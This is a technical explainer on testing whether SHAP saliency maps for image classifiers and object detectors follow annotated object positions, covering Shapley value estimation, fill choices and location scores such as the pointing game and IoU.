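# Testing whether SHAP saliency maps follow the true positions of objects in image classifiers and object detectors

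## What does the test check, and why is accuracy not enough?

An image classifier is a model that assigns a label to a photograph. Suppose one labels a photograph of a car on a road "car". The label is correct, but it does not show which pixels produced it. The shape of the car may have raised the score for "car", or the road may have, because most cars in the training photographs were on roads.

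Researchers often use a saliency map to tell whether the model recognised the car or the road. The map is a heat map laid over the image that gives each pixel or region an attribution, a number for how much it contributed to the model's output score. SHAP is one method of computing attributions. It gives each region its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the regions could be added to the image. Researchers then compare the SHAP map with the ground-truth box, the rectangle that a human annotator drew around the car. If most of the attribution lies inside the box, they usually conclude that the model recognised the car, and if it lies on the asphalt, that the model recognised the road. Both conclusions assume that the map correctly shows which parts of the image the model used.

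### What classifiers and detectors output

A classifier outputs a score for each class in its training data. For the photograph above, the scores might be 0.92 for "car", 0.05 for "truck" and very little for everything else, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. These class scores describe the whole image and not any location in it, so a classifier that relied on the asphalt can return the same scores as one that relied on the car.

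An object detector also returns positions. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents each detection as a vector with three parts. These are four coordinates for the corners of a box, an objectness score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the box holds an object of any class, and a list of class probabilities for that object. Some detectors, such as YOLOv3, output an objectness score, while others, such as Faster R-CNN, do not. Most detectors produce many overlapping candidate boxes, then discard the weak ones and the near-duplicates.

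Researchers run the location test on both classifiers and detectors. It is useful even on a detector, which already outputs a box around each object, because the evidence for a detection can lie outside that box. Petsiuk and colleagues developed D-RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the detection changes. Its maps highlighted the tap when the detector found a sink, although the tap was outside the predicted box, and the ski poles when it found skis. Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), who trained a detector to find harbour seals in drone photographs, similarly note in *On Thin Ice* that a box around a seal does not show which features triggered the detection.

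### Background correlation

A background correlation is a statistical link in the data between a label and something other than the object. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the example of cows, which tend to stand on grass, and camels, which tend to stand on sand. A classifier can tell the two apart from the ground alone, and will tend to do so if the ground is easier to learn than the animal. This lowers accuracy only on images where the link does not hold. The link still holds in an ordinary test set, because developers usually split a single collection of images into training and test sets.

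A classifier can be accurate without using the object it is supposed to recognize. In the Waterbirds benchmark, which consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background gets 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95%, and would score the same on any test set with the same mix. A model that uses the bird and makes occasional mistakes could also score 95%, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

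Roder and Schweighofer also built a set of synthetic images that closely resembles the case of the car and the road. It has four classes (sedan, minivan, SUV, pickup truck) in four settings (urban, highway, rural, off-road). Each class appears in only two of the settings in training, and the pairings are reversed in the test. A network with standard training classified 37.9% of the test images correctly, and 9.5% in the worst combination of vehicle and setting. The vehicles themselves were not too hard to recognise, since the same type of network reached 95.3% after training on images with the vehicles pasted onto each other's backgrounds.

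The low figure does not mean that the first network ignored the vehicles. Two classes share each pair of settings, so the background can only narrow the four classes to two, and the network needed the vehicle to tell those two apart. Reliance is a matter of degree. It means how much a model's output changes when someone alters a region in a stated way.

Everyday photographs give similar results. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, trained a classifier on COCO, a large collection of photographs in which objects from 80 classes are annotated. They then erased single objects from test photographs and filled the holes with another network. A classifier that relies on the object itself should give a lower "mouse" score to a photograph with its computer mouse erased than to any version with a different object erased. The classifier got this wrong in more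 than 90% of cases. Yet its average precision for "mouse" on the ordinary test was 0.88, where 1 would mean that it ranked every photograph with a mouse above every photograph without one.

Detectors depend on context too, including recent ones. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, took COCO photographs with a single object and replaced the background with another natural scene. Five detectors, among them YOLO26 and RF-DETR, missed between 90% and 227% more objects than on the originals. The standard summary score concealed much of this: YOLO26 missed 159% more objects while its average precision, taken over the whole range of new backgrounds, stayed at 93% of its original level. Compositing can leave artefacts, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted the objects in unaltered photographs by how strongly object and scene go together in a large image collection. Average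 precision was 23% to 35% lower for the fifth with the least typical pairings than for the middle fifth. (It was also somewhat lower for the most typical pairings, so a familiar background is not simply a help.)

All of these experiments needed edited images or a test set built or sorted for the purpose. A saliency map needs only the model and an ordinary photograph, which explains much of its appeal for checking whether a model relies on background correlations.

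### From the map to the model

The inference from a map to the model has three links:

1. The map lies on the object.
2. The map describes the model correctly.
3. Therefore the model relies on the object.

A location score measures how well a map agrees with an annotated position. One example is the attribution share, the fraction of the map's total attribution that lies inside the ground-truth box. Such a score measures only whether the map lies on the object. The calculation uses the map and the box but not the model, so a heat map painted by hand over the object would get a perfect score. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) therefore ask researchers to report agreement with the annotation separately from what the model relies on.

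A map's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model relies on, regardless of what a human would expect it to show. Using a well-known method does not guarantee faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every method of this kind rests on choices such as what it means for part of the input to be absent, or which input to compare against. The attributions have meaning only relative to those choices. For a SHAP map of a photograph, one such choice is the fill, which is the black, blur or other content that replaces a region when the method treats it as absent.

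In their survey, Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Methods that disagree this much cannot all reliably measure the same property of the model. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish an attribution from a causal effect, which is the change in the prediction after an outside intervention on a feature. Treating an attribution as a causal effect requires assumptions that researchers seldom state.

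### Judging the method or judging the model

Researchers use location scores for two purposes, and each purpose takes for granted what the other is trying to find out.

Some researchers rank explanation methods by computing maps for one fixed model with several methods and preferring the method whose maps fall on the objects. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for YOLOv3 with the pointing game, a location score that measures how often the highest point of the map falls on the annotated object. Against the ground-truth boxes, D-RISE scored 0.97, while two older methods based on the gradients of the class score got 0.73 and 0.52. This ranking assumes that YOLOv3 relies on the objects. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that when a model relies on context, a faithful map should highlight the context and would get a lower location score. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*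 (2025) computes its location scores only on correct detections and measures faithfulness separately. This excludes images on which the detector plainly failed, but the detector can still rely on context, such as the road, when it detects an object correctly.

Other studies trust the attribution method and use it to judge the model. In *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) trained a network on synthetic images of coloured shapes to decide whether the red shape counts as big or small among the others. It was right 91.5% of the time. The answer depends only on the red shape, the largest and the smallest, yet together these tended to receive less than half of the SHAP attribution. A second network, trained to decide whether a photograph contains a vehicle, was right 87.6% of the time, and a substantial part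 of its attribution fell inside the boxes around the vehicles. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the first network relies on spurious correlations and that the second focuses on the objects, as it should. They write that the results "prove" the first conclusion, which is too strong because, as they acknowledge, the procedure depends on the explanations being faithful to some degree.

A low location score alone is not enough to tell whether the model or the map is at fault. Akter and colleagues trained a network to sort brain scans into three tumour types. For pituitary tumours its accuracy was about 95%, yet the highest point of the map fell on the tumour in only 7% of scans. The network may rely on something other than the tumour, which is plausible because earlier work on the same collection had predicted the tumour type from other information, including the anatomy and the choice of slice.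 Or the network may rely on the tumour and the map may be inaccurate. The maps came from Grad-CAM, which works from a late layer of the network and so produces a grid much coarser than the scan. Akter and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

The seal detector gives an idea of how much a score can depend on the method. Zhou and colleagues applied three methods to the same detector and the same 76 test images. The highest point of the map fell inside the box for 95% of the seals with LayerCAM, 92% with LIME and 70% with HiResCAM. Because the detector was the same, the gap of 25 percentage points must come from the methods. HiResCAM alone could have wrongly suggested that the detector finds three seals in ten by something other than the seal. Zhou and colleagues also obtained evidence about the detector that did not depend on the maps. When they masked the seals, the detections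 vanished in 97% of cases. Experimenters can also plant a cue in the training images, so that they know in advance what the model is likely to rely on.

### Confirmation bias

High scores are ambiguous as well, but people are much less suspicious of them. Confirmation bias is the tendency to gather evidence for what one already expects and to neglect evidence against it. It leads people to accept a saliency map because it shows what they expected to see. Cinà and colleagues describe a clinician who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from images and sees heat maps that highlight fat in the liver. Because fatty liver is a known metabolic condition, the clinician may assume that the model has learned to detect it and trust the model more, even though the maps show only where the attribution lies. Cinà and colleagues also cite experiments on risk assessment and real estate in which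 people who were given predictions with explanations showed this bias.

This mistake is very easy to make with some saliency methods. Petsiuk and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers and found that the maps from some widely accepted methods hardly changed. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in any picture. A map of this kind would neatly follow the bodywork of the car in the photograph, whatever the model had learned.

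A numerical score gives some protection against picking out only the convincing maps, because it applies one criterion to every image and researchers can set that criterion before they see any maps. But the ground-truth box only marks where people expect the evidence to be, and the edge-detector map of the car would score well against it.

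## How does SHAP divide a score among the parts of an image?

SHAP computes its map from the scores that the model gives to altered copies of the photograph, so the map depends on the model, unlike one that only traces outlines. In each copy, some regions keep their own pixels and a fill, such as plain black, covers the rest. SHAP takes the difference between the score for the whole photograph and the score for the fill alone, and divides it among the regions.

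### The Shapley value

SHAP divides the score using a rule from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to share a group's earnings among its members when each member's usefulness depends on who else takes part. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies the rule to a model's output. For an image, the regions correspond to the employees and the model's score to the profit.

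Suppose someone cuts the photograph of the car into two regions, the car and the background, and a classifier gives these scores for "car":

| Visible regions | Score for "car" |
|--|--|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Car only | 0.6 |
| Background only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If the car comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.6, a gain of 0.5. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. Its SHAP value is the average, 0.55. The background adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. The car's attribution share is 0.55 out of 0.8, or 69%.

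For any number of regions, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of region $i$, $N$ is the set of all regions, and $n$ is their number. The sum runs over every set $S$ of regions that does not contain $i$, including the empty set, and $|S|$ is the number of regions in $S$. $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, so the square bracket is the change in score when region $i$ is also made visible.

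The fraction is a weight, which Sarpong and Commey explain as the probability that, in a random order of all the regions, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two regions, both weights are 1/2. With three, the weight is 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways it can come in the middle.

Game theorists call the function $v$ a game. The formula needs only the values of $v$, so the choices of model, output score and fill affect the result only by changing those values.

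### What the four properties promise

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity in every game. These four properties are the usual argument for SHAP over other methods, but it is easy to overestimate what they guarantee.

Efficiency means that the SHAP values add up to the score for the whole photograph minus the score for the fill alone, as 0.55 and 0.25 added up to 0.8. A region's SHAP value can still differ from the drop in score when that region is hidden. Hiding the car in the example lowers the score by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3.

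By symmetry, two regions get equal values if adding either one to any set of the other regions changes the score by the same amount. The two regions need not match in size or appearance, so a small headlight can get the same value as a large stretch of road.

Under the dummy property, a region has a SHAP value of zero if it never changes the score, whichever other regions are visible. A region with a value of zero can still affect the score, because its effects can average out to zero if it raises the score in some combinations and lowers it in others.

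Linearity means that if one score is a weighted sum of two others, its SHAP values are the same weighted sum of their SHAP values. Subtracting the map for "truck" from the map for "car" therefore gives the map for the "car" score minus the "truck" score. But classifiers usually turn raw scores into probabilities with a non-linear function, so linearity doesn't give the map for a probability from the maps for the raw scores. The map for the raw "car" score and the map for the probability of "car" can give the car different shares of the attribution.

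Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. One of them, consistency, requires that a region's value not fall if the model changes so that the region adds at least as much as before to every set of other regions.

Chen and colleagues warn that all these guarantees apply to the game, and that people mistake them for guarantees about the model. Changing the fill creates a new game with new SHAP values, and the four properties hold equally for both sets of values, so they can't be used to determine which fill is right.

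### Interaction

The car added 0.5 alone and 0.6 next to the background. The difference is the interaction of the two regions, the part of the score that appears only when both are visible:

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{car}) - v(\text{background}) + v(\text{neither}) = 0.9 - 0.6 - 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.1$$

The car and the background together add 0.1 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and SHAP splits this extra evenly between them. The car gets 0.55 (the 0.5 it adds alone plus 0.05), and the background gets 0.25 (0.2 plus 0.05). A heat map with one number per region can't show that part of each number is shared. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe as an extension of the Shapley value to groups of features, would list 0.5 for the car, 0.2 for the background and 0.1 for the pair.

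In some games, the whole score comes from interaction between the players. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If an absent input counts as 0, the output is 0 unless both inputs are present, so each gets 1/2. They then count the first input as 1 even when it is absent. Now the second input gets the whole 1 and the first gets 0, although the model and the prediction are the same.

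Interaction can also be negative. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide up a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, SHAP gives each symptom 1, the average of +5 (the change when it is added first) and −3 (the change when it is added second). Removing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5, even though its SHAP value is positive. So a positive SHAP value does not guarantee that the score falls when an image region is removed.

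Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with two other methods, LIME and DeepLIFT, and they count this in SHAP's favour. But the participants knew exactly how the score worked. With an image classifier nobody knows this, so agreement with human expectations is much weaker evidence.

### From pixels to regions

The formula uses the score for every subset of the regions, and $n$ regions have $2^n$ subsets. Two regions therefore require 4 scores, and 20 regions require 1,048,576. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and the number of subsets of those pixels has more than 15,000 digits.

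Researchers therefore usually treat groups of pixels as the units, such as the squares of a grid or superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar colour. *BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2023), which computes approximate Shapley values for object detectors, uses patches for the further reason that changing one pixel hardly affects the output. It spreads the value of each patch evenly over its pixels, so if a patch straddles the edge of the car, the pixels on both sides get the same attribution.

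The choice of units also changes how much the car gets in total. Consider a classifier that gives a score of 1 when the whole image is visible and 0 when any part is missing. With two regions, the car and the background, each gets 1/2. Now cut the car into a front and a rear. All three regions are equally necessary, so each gets 1/3, and the car's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3 although the classifier and the photograph are the same. Cutting the background more finely has the opposite effect. This is an extreme case, since the whole score comes from interaction, but any interaction among three or more regions can shift the totals the same way.

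Even after grouping, a 14 by 14 grid has 196 regions, far too many for an exact calculation. The most direct approximation is to reveal the regions one at a time in random orders and average the change in score that each region brings. Chen and colleagues note that these estimates are correct on average and that the changes within each order add up to the right total. The estimates are noisy with few orders.

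### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the same values from a linear regression. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. On an image it has three steps:

1. Draw random sets of regions, and for each set make a copy of the photograph with the fill over all the other regions.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which regions are visible.

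The linear formula is

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if the fill covers it. The fitted coefficients $\phi_i$ are the estimated SHAP values. Errors on some copies count for more than errors on others. A copy with $k$ visible regions has the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

in which $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ regions out of $n$. The weight is infinite when no region or every region is visible, so the formula has to match those two scores exactly. Among the rest, the weights favour copies that are almost empty or almost complete. With 196 regions, all the copies with a single visible region together weigh about 49 times as much as all those with exactly half the regions visible.

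The two-region example shows why this works. Matching the empty copy exactly makes $\phi_0$ equal to 0.1, and matching the full photograph exactly makes the two SHAP values add up to 0.8. A value of 0.5 for the car would perfectly fit the copy with only the car, and a value of 0.2 for the background would perfectly fit the copy with only the background. These add up to 0.7, which is 0.1 too low. Both copies have the same weight, so the best fit splits the missing 0.1 equally between the regions, which again gives 0.55 for the car and 0.25 for the background.

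Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights, fitting KernelSHAP to all possible copies gives the exact Shapley values for any model, linear or not. The error comes from using only a sample of the copies. Chen and colleagues measured this error on three data tables with tree-based models. With 10 and with 79 features, the most accurate method was a version of KernelSHAP that pairs every sampled set with its complement. With 280 features, methods that spend more samples on the features with the most variable effects did better. An image divided into a grid of 196 squares has a number of features within this range. Two runs of KernelSHAP on the same photograph can give visibly different maps if the sample is small. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes sampled SHAP values also discuss whether the estimates had converged.

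### DeepSHAP

Running a large network thousands of times per photograph takes a lot of computation. DeepSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, avoids this by using the network's internal calculations, and it can give a value to every pixel. It compares the photograph with a reference image, which serves as the fill. For each small component of the network, it divides the change in the component's output between the two images by the change in its input. It then multiplies these ratios backwards along each route from the class score to a pixel, adds up the results for the different routes, and multiplies the total by the difference between the pixel's values in the photograph and the reference.

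This is fast, but in general it does not give the exact Shapley values. Take a tiny network with two inputs that computes $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and replaces a negative result with zero. Both inputs are 1 and both references are 0. The sum before the last step goes from −1 to 2, and the output goes from 0 to 2, so the ratio for the last step is 2/3. DeepSHAP gives the inputs 4/3 and 2/3. The exact values are 3/2 and 1/2. (Sarpong and Commey write that the method is exact for networks of this kind with a single reference, which this example contradicts. Chen and colleagues call it biased.)

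Both pairs of numbers add up to 2, so a correct total is no evidence that the division is correct. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* extends the backward rule to chains of different models, and it too requires an attribution method that gives the correct total for each model in the chain. Kuroki and Yamasaki point out more generally that an approximation of the Shapley value may lose the properties that justified using the Shapley value.

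### Hierarchical partitions and Owen values

The SHAP software package also includes the Partition Explainer, which reduces computation by skipping most combinations of regions. It cuts the image in half along its longer side, then keeps halving the pieces. The resulting values are Owen values.

Suppose the first cut separates left from right and the next cuts separate top from bottom. The value of the left half is the average of what it adds to the score when the right half is hidden and when it is visible. The value of the top left quarter is the average of what it adds in four situations, because the bottom left quarter and the right half can each be hidden or visible, and the right half is always treated as a whole. An exact Shapley calculation would need eight situations, because it would also include those in which only one of the right-hand quarters is visible.

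The saving grows with the number of regions, but so does the number of times the model must be run. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) shows that a full tree with $d$ levels of cuts takes on the order of $4^d$ runs. Ten levels give 1,024 regions and need about a million runs. The software therefore works within a set number of runs (100, 500 or 1,000 in *ShapBPT*) and always cuts the region with the largest total attribution next. If it never cuts a region, it spreads that region's value evenly over its pixels. This can hide two parts of a large region that have equal and opposite effects on the score, because the region's total is near zero and the software may never cut it.

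Owen values and Shapley values generally differ. In the example of the classifier that needs to see everything, suppose the first cut separates the car from the background. The car then keeps a total of 1/2 however finely later cuts divide it, whereas its Shapley total rose to 2/3. But a cut down the middle of a photograph rarely separates an object from its background. Rashid and colleagues replace the straight cuts with a tree that merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so the regions tend to follow visible outlines. Those outlines come from the photograph, not the model, so a crisp edge around the car in such a map is not by itself evidence that the model relies on the car's shape.

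### Fill

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a region of a photograph means replacing its pixels. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists the replacements in use. Some methods set the pixels to zero, which usually means black, or to a default such as grey. Others blur the region, extend the neighbouring pixels into it, or use a generative model to fill it with plausible content (inpainting). Each choice gives the partly hidden copies different scores and so defines a different game, with different SHAP values for the same model and photograph.

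None of these fills is neutral. A classifier may well have learned to associate black with night or tyres, although Kuroki and Yamasaki treat a black image as carrying no information. A flat fill also leaves hard-edged blank patches unlike anything in the training data, and *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) cautions that attributions based on such unrealistic inputs can mislead. Blur looks more natural but leaves some information in place. *Explaining by Removing* gives the example of a mountain, which is so large and smooth that blurring does not remove it.

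With a flat fill, SHAP also misses any region that already looks exactly like the fill. Covering that region leaves the image unchanged, so the model gives the same score whether or not the region is covered. The difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ is therefore zero for every $S$, and the region's SHAP value is exactly zero.

Now suppose that the car in the photograph is completely black and the fill is black too. The copy with only the car visible is then all black, and the copy with only the background visible is identical to the original photograph. If the score is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, the background gets the full 0.8 and the car's attribution share is 0%, even if the classifier recognised the car by its silhouette. The dummy property requires this result. A real black car has reflections and windows that differ from the fill, so parts of it would usually get a nonzero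 attribution.

The same effect can also make a model look better than it is. Chen and colleagues note that with a mean fill, regions that resemble the mean tend to get too little attribution. The mean colour of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers often train classifiers on, is grey, and so is asphalt. A classifier that relies heavily on the road could therefore get a map that barely shows the road and puts most of the attribution on a brightly coloured car.

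One remedy is to average the maps from several fills. Because SHAP values are linear, the averaged map gives the SHAP values of the averaged game. A black car then gets credit from every fill that is not black, but the model must run more times.

### Interventional and conditional SHAP

One can draw fills from real photographs instead of choosing them by hand. There are two ways to do this, which define two versions of SHAP.

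Interventional SHAP draws the absent parts independently of what is visible. If the car is visible and the background is absent, the background comes from a randomly chosen photograph, which may show a kitchen or the open sea. The score for a set of visible regions is the average over many such draws:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, $x_S$ is the visible part of the photograph, $X_{\bar S}$ is the randomly drawn content for the absent part, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The name refers to an intervention on the pixels that go into the model, not on the scene itself. Many researchers call this version marginal SHAP. A single fixed fill is the special case in which every draw gives the same image.

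Conditional SHAP draws the absent parts given what is visible. With a car in view, the background would mostly be streets, driveways and car parks, in the proportions in which they occur around such cars:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Now $X$ is a random photograph from the data, and the average covers only photographs whose visible part matches $x_S$. The two versions agree if the parts of an image are statistically independent, but in photographs they rarely are. Conditional SHAP is much harder to compute, because almost no two photographs share exactly the same visible part. Among the usual fills, inpainting comes closest to conditional SHAP, because the generative model produces content that fits the surroundings.

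Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional average. To make the calculation feasible, they assumed that the features are independent, which turns the conditional average into the interventional average. As a further shortcut, they assumed that the model is linear, which lets a single mean value fill in for missing features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) therefore classes KernelSHAP as an interventional method, despite its conditional definition.

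## How is a map scored against the object's true position?

Researchers use four main location scores, and these can rank the same two maps in opposite orders.

All four scores need a single attribution for each pixel. Methods that work on individual pixels, such as DeepSHAP, give one attribution for each of a pixel's three colour values, and these have to be combined. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no consensus on how to do this. They tried ten ways and reported the one that gave the best result for each attribution method and each score, so their figures are best cases.

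In the formulas below, $I$ is the set of pixels in the image, $B$ is the set of pixels inside the ground-truth box, $|B|$ is the number of pixels in $B$, and $a_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$.

### The four scores

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest pixel lies on the annotated object, and otherwise a miss. The score for a set of images is

$$\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

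Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced this score in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). They also accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the annotation, to make the comparison fair to coarse maps. This margin is generous for small objects, since it turns a 20 by 20 pixel object into a 50 by 50 pixel target with more than six times the area. *CAMERAS* (2021) criticizes the score for not measuring how precise the rest of the map is.

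The attribution share uses the whole map:

$$\frac{\sum_{p \in B} a_p}{\sum_{p \in I} a_p}$$

*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced it as the "energy-based pointing game", and Arras and colleagues call it relevance mass accuracy.

A third score depends only on the ranking of the pixels. If the box contains $n$ pixels, take the $n$ pixels with the highest attributions, $T_n$, and compute the fraction of them that lie in the box:

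$$\frac{|T_n \cap B|}{n}$$

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, used this score, and Arras and colleagues call it relevance rank accuracy.

The fourth score, intersection over union (IoU), first cuts the map at some level and keeps the set $A$ of pixels above it:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The IoU equals 1 only if the pixels above the threshold exactly fill the box. Because the result depends on the threshold, Rashid and colleagues try every threshold and report two numbers. The first is the highest IoU at any threshold, which is optimistic because finding that threshold requires the annotation. The second is the average IoU as the fraction of pixels kept goes from 0 to 1. Even a perfect map averages less than 1, by an amount that depends on the object's size. If the object covers a fraction $s$ of the image, a perfect map gets $s/2 + s\ln(1/s)$,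 which is 0.28 for an object that covers a tenth of the image and 0.60 for one that covers half.

The scores can diverge widely. Suppose, for example, that an image has 1,000 pixels and the box around the car contains 100 of them. Map A spreads all its attribution evenly over 20 pixels of a headlight. Map B gives 2 units to every pixel in the box and 1 unit to each of 300 road pixels outside it.

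| Score | Map A (headlight) | Map B (car and road) |
|--|--|--|
| Pointing game | hit | hit |
| Attribution share | 100% | 40% |
| Top $n$ pixels in the box | about 27% | 100% |
| IoU at the best level | 20% | 100% |

Map A does badly on the third score because only 20 pixels have any attribution. The other 80 places in the top 100 go to pixels tied at zero, and a random choice among those adds only six or seven from the box. Arras and colleagues write that neither of their two scores requires the attribution to cover the whole object. This is true of the share, but map A loses most of its rank score because its attribution covers only part of the object. They rightly criticize IoU for requiring full coverage, since a classifier may rely on only part of an object. Map A is the faithful map if this classifier relies on the headlight alone.

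Zhang and colleagues saw this with two versions of their method. The second version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which leaves mainly the most distinctive parts of the animal. On one network it raised the pointing game score from 79.3% to 85.1%. They also drew a box around everything above a cutoff in each map and counted an error if the box's IoU with the annotated box was too low. On this test the second version did much worse, with errors on 57.0% of images against 38.7% for the first.

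### Negative attributions

The formula for the attribution share assumes that no attribution is negative, but SHAP values often are. Suppose the regions on the object have SHAP values of +0.30 and −0.05, and the regions on the background have +0.30 and −0.25. There are three obvious ways to compute the share:

| Treatment of sign | On the object | Whole image | Share |
|--|--|--|--|
| Positive values only | 0.30 | 0.60 | 50% |
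| Absolute values | 0.35 | 0.90 | 39% |
| Signed sums | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

With positive values only, the object's share measures how much of the support for the label comes from the object. With absolute values, it measures the object's part of all effects on the score, including those of background that counts against the label. With signed sums, it measures the object's part of the net change in score, so a background with large positive and negative effects can look almost irrelevant because they cancel. This share also has no upper limit. If the −0.25 were −0.35, the background's net contribution would be negative and the object's share would be 125%.

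Before computing the share, *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In the example, this gives 58% if the four regions are equal in size. Rescaling a SHAP map this way also gives positive weight to regions with a SHAP value of zero, even though they had no part in the score.

The size of the regions also affects the score. If the software had treated the object as one region and the background as another, their values might have been +0.25 and +0.05, and every treatment in the table would have given 83%. With finer regions, positive and negative values don't cancel before the share is computed.

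Noise has a similar effect. For example, a grid of 196 squares might have 20 on the object, with values of +0.04 each, and 176 on the background, with true values of zero. If sampling error gives the background squares values of about 0.005 in either direction, their absolute values add up to 0.88, and the object's share drops from 100% to 48%. If only positive values are counted, it drops to 65%. With signed sums, the errors mostly cancel. A low share can therefore result from running KernelSHAP with too few samples.

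Rashid and colleagues considered the mass and rank scores for their SHAP maps but dropped them because both rely on non-negative values. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, instead treat positive and negative attribution separately. They make mosaics of four photographs, two of which show the target class, and sum each kind of attribution over the target photographs and over the others. Positive attribution on the target and negative attribution elsewhere count as correct. From these sums they compute the usual scores for classifiers, such as specificity, which here is the fraction of the attribution on the other photographs that is negative. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the best method averaged below 0.6 on mosaics from ImageNet, where 0.5 is chance.

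Counting negative attribution elsewhere as correct makes sense in a mosaic, where the other photographs show other classes. It works less well in an ordinary photograph. If a strip of sea behind a car lowers the score for "car", the model is using the background, and a test for background correlations should detect that.

### Area share as the chance level

How good an attribution share is depends on how much of the image the box covers. If half the attribution falls inside the box, it is five times as dense there as over the whole image when the box covers 10% of the image, but denser outside the box when the box covers 60%. A uniform map would get an attribution share equal to the box's share of the image area, $|B|/|I|$. This area share is also the baseline for the other scores. A random pixel lands in the box with this probability, a random ranking puts on average this fraction of its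 top $n$ pixels there, and keeping every pixel in the image gives an IoU equal to it.

A score is therefore hard to interpret without the share of the image that the object's box covers, and so is any pass mark based on that score. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* compares six methods on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, with average scores from 48% to 52%. The ranking is clear enough, but if the boxes covered 45% of the image area on average, all six methods would be close to chance.

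The area share is a fairly low bar, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that always points at the centre of the image, whatever the image or model. It scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with annotated boxes, and 27.7% on COCO. One established attribution method scored only 68.1% on VOC with one network. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results on harder photographs, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and an object of another category is present. The centre rule still got 42.6% of these right on VOC.

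Schulz and colleagues used only photographs whose box covers less than 33% of the image, which left 11,849 from the ImageNet validation set. They scored each map by the fraction of its $n$ highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the box, where $n$ is the number of pixels in the box. A random map scored 0.167, so the boxes must have covered about a sixth of the image on average. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.465 and their own method 0.620.

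They rejected the attribution share because a few extreme pixels can dominate the sum. On ResNet-50, plain gradient maps had the highest share of any method. When scored by the top $n$ pixels, the same maps got 0.259, the lowest result of any method except the random one. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method can even get a perfect share by giving all its attribution to one pixel. SHAP on a grid is less exposed to this problem than gradients are, because it spreads each value over a whole square, but a single square with a very large value can still determine the share.

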